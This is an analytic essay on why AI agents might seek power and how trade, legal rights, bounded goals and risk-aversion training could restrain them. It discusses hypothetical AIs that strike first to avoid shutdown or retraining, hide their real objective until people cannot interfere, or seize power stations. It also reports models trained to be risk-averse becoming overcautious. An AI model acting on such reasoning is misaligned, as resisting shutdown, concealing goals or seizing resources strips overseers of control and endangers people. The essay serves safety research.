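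### Goals that never end

The instrumental agent gave up control in December because it had finished its task. If the company had told it to keep cutting costs for as long as the company existed, it would never finish. Neither would an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. The finance manager would find it as hard to take control back from such an agent as from one that wanted power for its own sake.

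Unlike an AI that wants power for its own sake, an AI that wants control only to cut costs would give it up for something that cut costs more. But if control is the best way to cut costs, nobody can offer it anything better. So when an AI's goal is open-ended, whether it wants power for its own sake may matter less than whether people can offer it something that serves its goal better than control does.

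### Making cooperation pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people could offer to trade with AIs that are at least as capable as humans and have goals that humans don't share. Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. The developer has every reason to shut it down or retrain it, which gives the AI reason to strike first.

They illustrate this with a game in which people and the AI each decide whether to attack, which for people includes shutting the AI down. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing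 more to lose.

A law against deleting AIs may not reliably solve the problem. In one version of the game, it makes obedience worth 1,500 to the AI, more than the 1,000 it gets from fighting. But this protection reduces people's payoff, so the AI may doubt that they will keep it up. The result also depends on the payoffs chosen. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 of that to stop it from fighting. They would then have less than 3,000 left, so they would do better to leave the AI alone.

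Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be useless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a reason not to attack.

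In this calculation, a trade ten years from now is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean more trades were needed. But a steady discount limits the total value of even an endless series of trades. With one trade a day and a discount of 20% a year, the total never reaches the value of 5,000 trades made today. A one-in-five chance each year that the developer replaces the AI would have the same effect. Bigger trades would raise the total, so the argument could still hold, but the AI would need to expect a long future.

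Each side must also expect the other to cooperate. If the AI thinks people are about to attack, it still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights for AIs would signal that people intend to keep trading.

### Can trade satisfy a love of power?

The AI in this argument wants resources for some other goal, such as finding as many prime numbers as possible. A power-loving AI could also get some of what it wants through trade. If it owned property, it could hire people and tell them what to do, as any employer can.

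But employees agree to the job and can leave. An AI with a dominance motive wants people to give in against their will, which a voluntary contract can't provide. Political power is also hard to create through trade. Trading a vaccine for computing time can make both sides richer, but if an AI gains the final say over a country's laws, its citizens lose it. Salib and Goldstein objected to a law against deletion because one side's gain is the other's loss, and the same objection applies to giving a power-loving AI what it wants.

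Trade might still restrain such an AI if it had a mild desire for power and a strong desire for something else. Most people who paid for power in the experiments gave up only small sums. An AI like them would probably take the computing time, but one like a founder who turns down a fortune to stay in charge would not.

A power-loving AI has one reason to keep people alive, since it can't have power over them if they are dead. An AI that wants only resources might have no use for people.

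### When the bargain breaks down

People can trade with an AI only while they have something it wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could continue even after AI is better than people at every job. The AI that looks for primes might be excellent at repairing servers, but if repairs use computing power that could be finding primes, it is better off paying people to do them. But the argument holds only if people don't need the resource the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, which people need to survive, its best plan may be to seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

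Trade also depends on war being destructive. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, it could expect about 93% from fighting, so people could keep at most 7% in a peaceful division.

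Trading could itself make an AI this strong, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would ban AIs from doing either without human oversight and from buying political influence, and would make them disclose how they use their computing power. An AI with property would at least have something to lose if it broke these rules. But an AI might hide its real objective until people could no longer interfere, a worry that *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes. People could then learn little from years of honest trading about what the AI would do once it was strong enough to win.

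Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. That is true in their game, but the game may overstate how likely such an AI is to attack. If only 5% of these AIs would attack without rights, but 10% would attack once rights had let them become strong enough to do so safely, rights would make conflict more likely.

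### Goals with a limit, and agents that avoid gambles

People could also try to build AI systems that gain little from extra power. One way is to give them bounded goals, which an agent can fully achieve. For example, the bicycle maker could ask for parts for 20,000 bicycles by December, for no more than £4 million, and give no credit for spending less.

This removes the endless search for savings, but the agent may still want to be more certain of success. If control over payments raised its chance of getting the parts on time from 98% to 99%, it would want that control. But it would have little reason to try anything drastic, because Tarsney's reasoning about risky bids for power implies that it should attempt a takeover only if the takeover was more than 98% likely to work.

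The company would also want to be able to switch the agent off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. This is hard to achieve because if the company gave the agent the maximum score for being switched off, so that it wouldn't resist, the agent might try to get itself switched off in a year when parts were scarce.

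Another approach is to make AI systems averse to risk. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed this as a way to make deals with AIs affordable, according to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026). Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing $1 billion by rebelling, and gets nothing if it fails. If it cares only about its average winnings, people would have to pay it more than $100 million to cooperate.

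Dhoot and colleagues instead tried to train models to value a gain of *x* dollars at −e^(−0.01*x*). This value rises with *x*, but by less and less, and never reaches zero. An agent with these preferences would accept about $38 in place of an even chance of $100. It would give up its 10% chance of $1 billion for about $11, because −100 × ln(0.9) is roughly 10.5. Even if rebellion were 99% likely to succeed, the agent would give up that chance for about $461.

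In effect, this agent picks whichever option is most likely to bring it a few hundred dollars, so a deal works only if it trusts people to pay. If it thought they would keep their word 80% of the time and that rebellion would work 90% of the time, it would rebel however much they offered.

The researchers wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four language models to behave as if they always had such a description in their instructions. They then tested the models on questions in a different form, for instance with the choice hidden inside a larger task. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose the option that fit the character's preferences 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original question format. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious,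 turning down gambles it should have accepted.

As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. In the Gemma models, some of the caution also spread to decisions about a user's money, where it could be expensive. In one test question, the "correct" choice is worth about $14,000 on average and the riskier one about $679,000. A company might be glad if its purchasing agent made the cautious choice with the agent's own money, but not with the company's. However, the money in that question was imaginary, and models don't always act on the preferences they state.

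Risk aversion about money wouldn't restrain an AI that wanted power for its own sake. It might turn down a gamble on $1 billion and still gamble on ruling a country. People would have to make it risk-averse about power too, so that it valued commanding ten people nearly as much as commanding ten million. Russell's claim that the love of power is insatiable doesn't rule out such an AI, since an agent can always want more power and still care very little about the next increase.

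### What keeps powerful people in check

Even people who love power usually face limits on what they can do with it, and some of these limits may not apply to AI.

People are roughly equal in strength. Hobbes pointed out that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, and foragers rely on this when they act together against a bully. A much more capable AI might not be vulnerable in this way. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could preserve some balance of power with a system that would cripple the production of advanced computer chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI badly and people much less.

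A dictator also has limited time, perhaps forty years, so his rivals can wait for him to grow old. An AI doesn't age, so it could outlast human rivals. But developers replace models often, and an AI that expected to be replaced within a year would have less time than most politicians and more reason to hurry.

Fear of punishment restrains people because they have bodies, families and savings. Prison would do little to deter a program that can run elsewhere, and a fine would not deter one that owns nothing. If an AI has copies that share its goal, deleting one of them may not hinder that goal much.

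Finally, powerful people depend on others, who can refuse to help. A tyrant needs soldiers to obey him and officials to collect his taxes. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so AI systems could become numerous enough to gain a great deal of power by cooperating with one another. People might also give AI systems power voluntarily, for example by letting them control military drones. For now, though, AI systems depend on people to build their chips, supply their electricity and repair their data centres. An AI that wanted power, whatever its reason, would have to keep those people willing to work or replace them.
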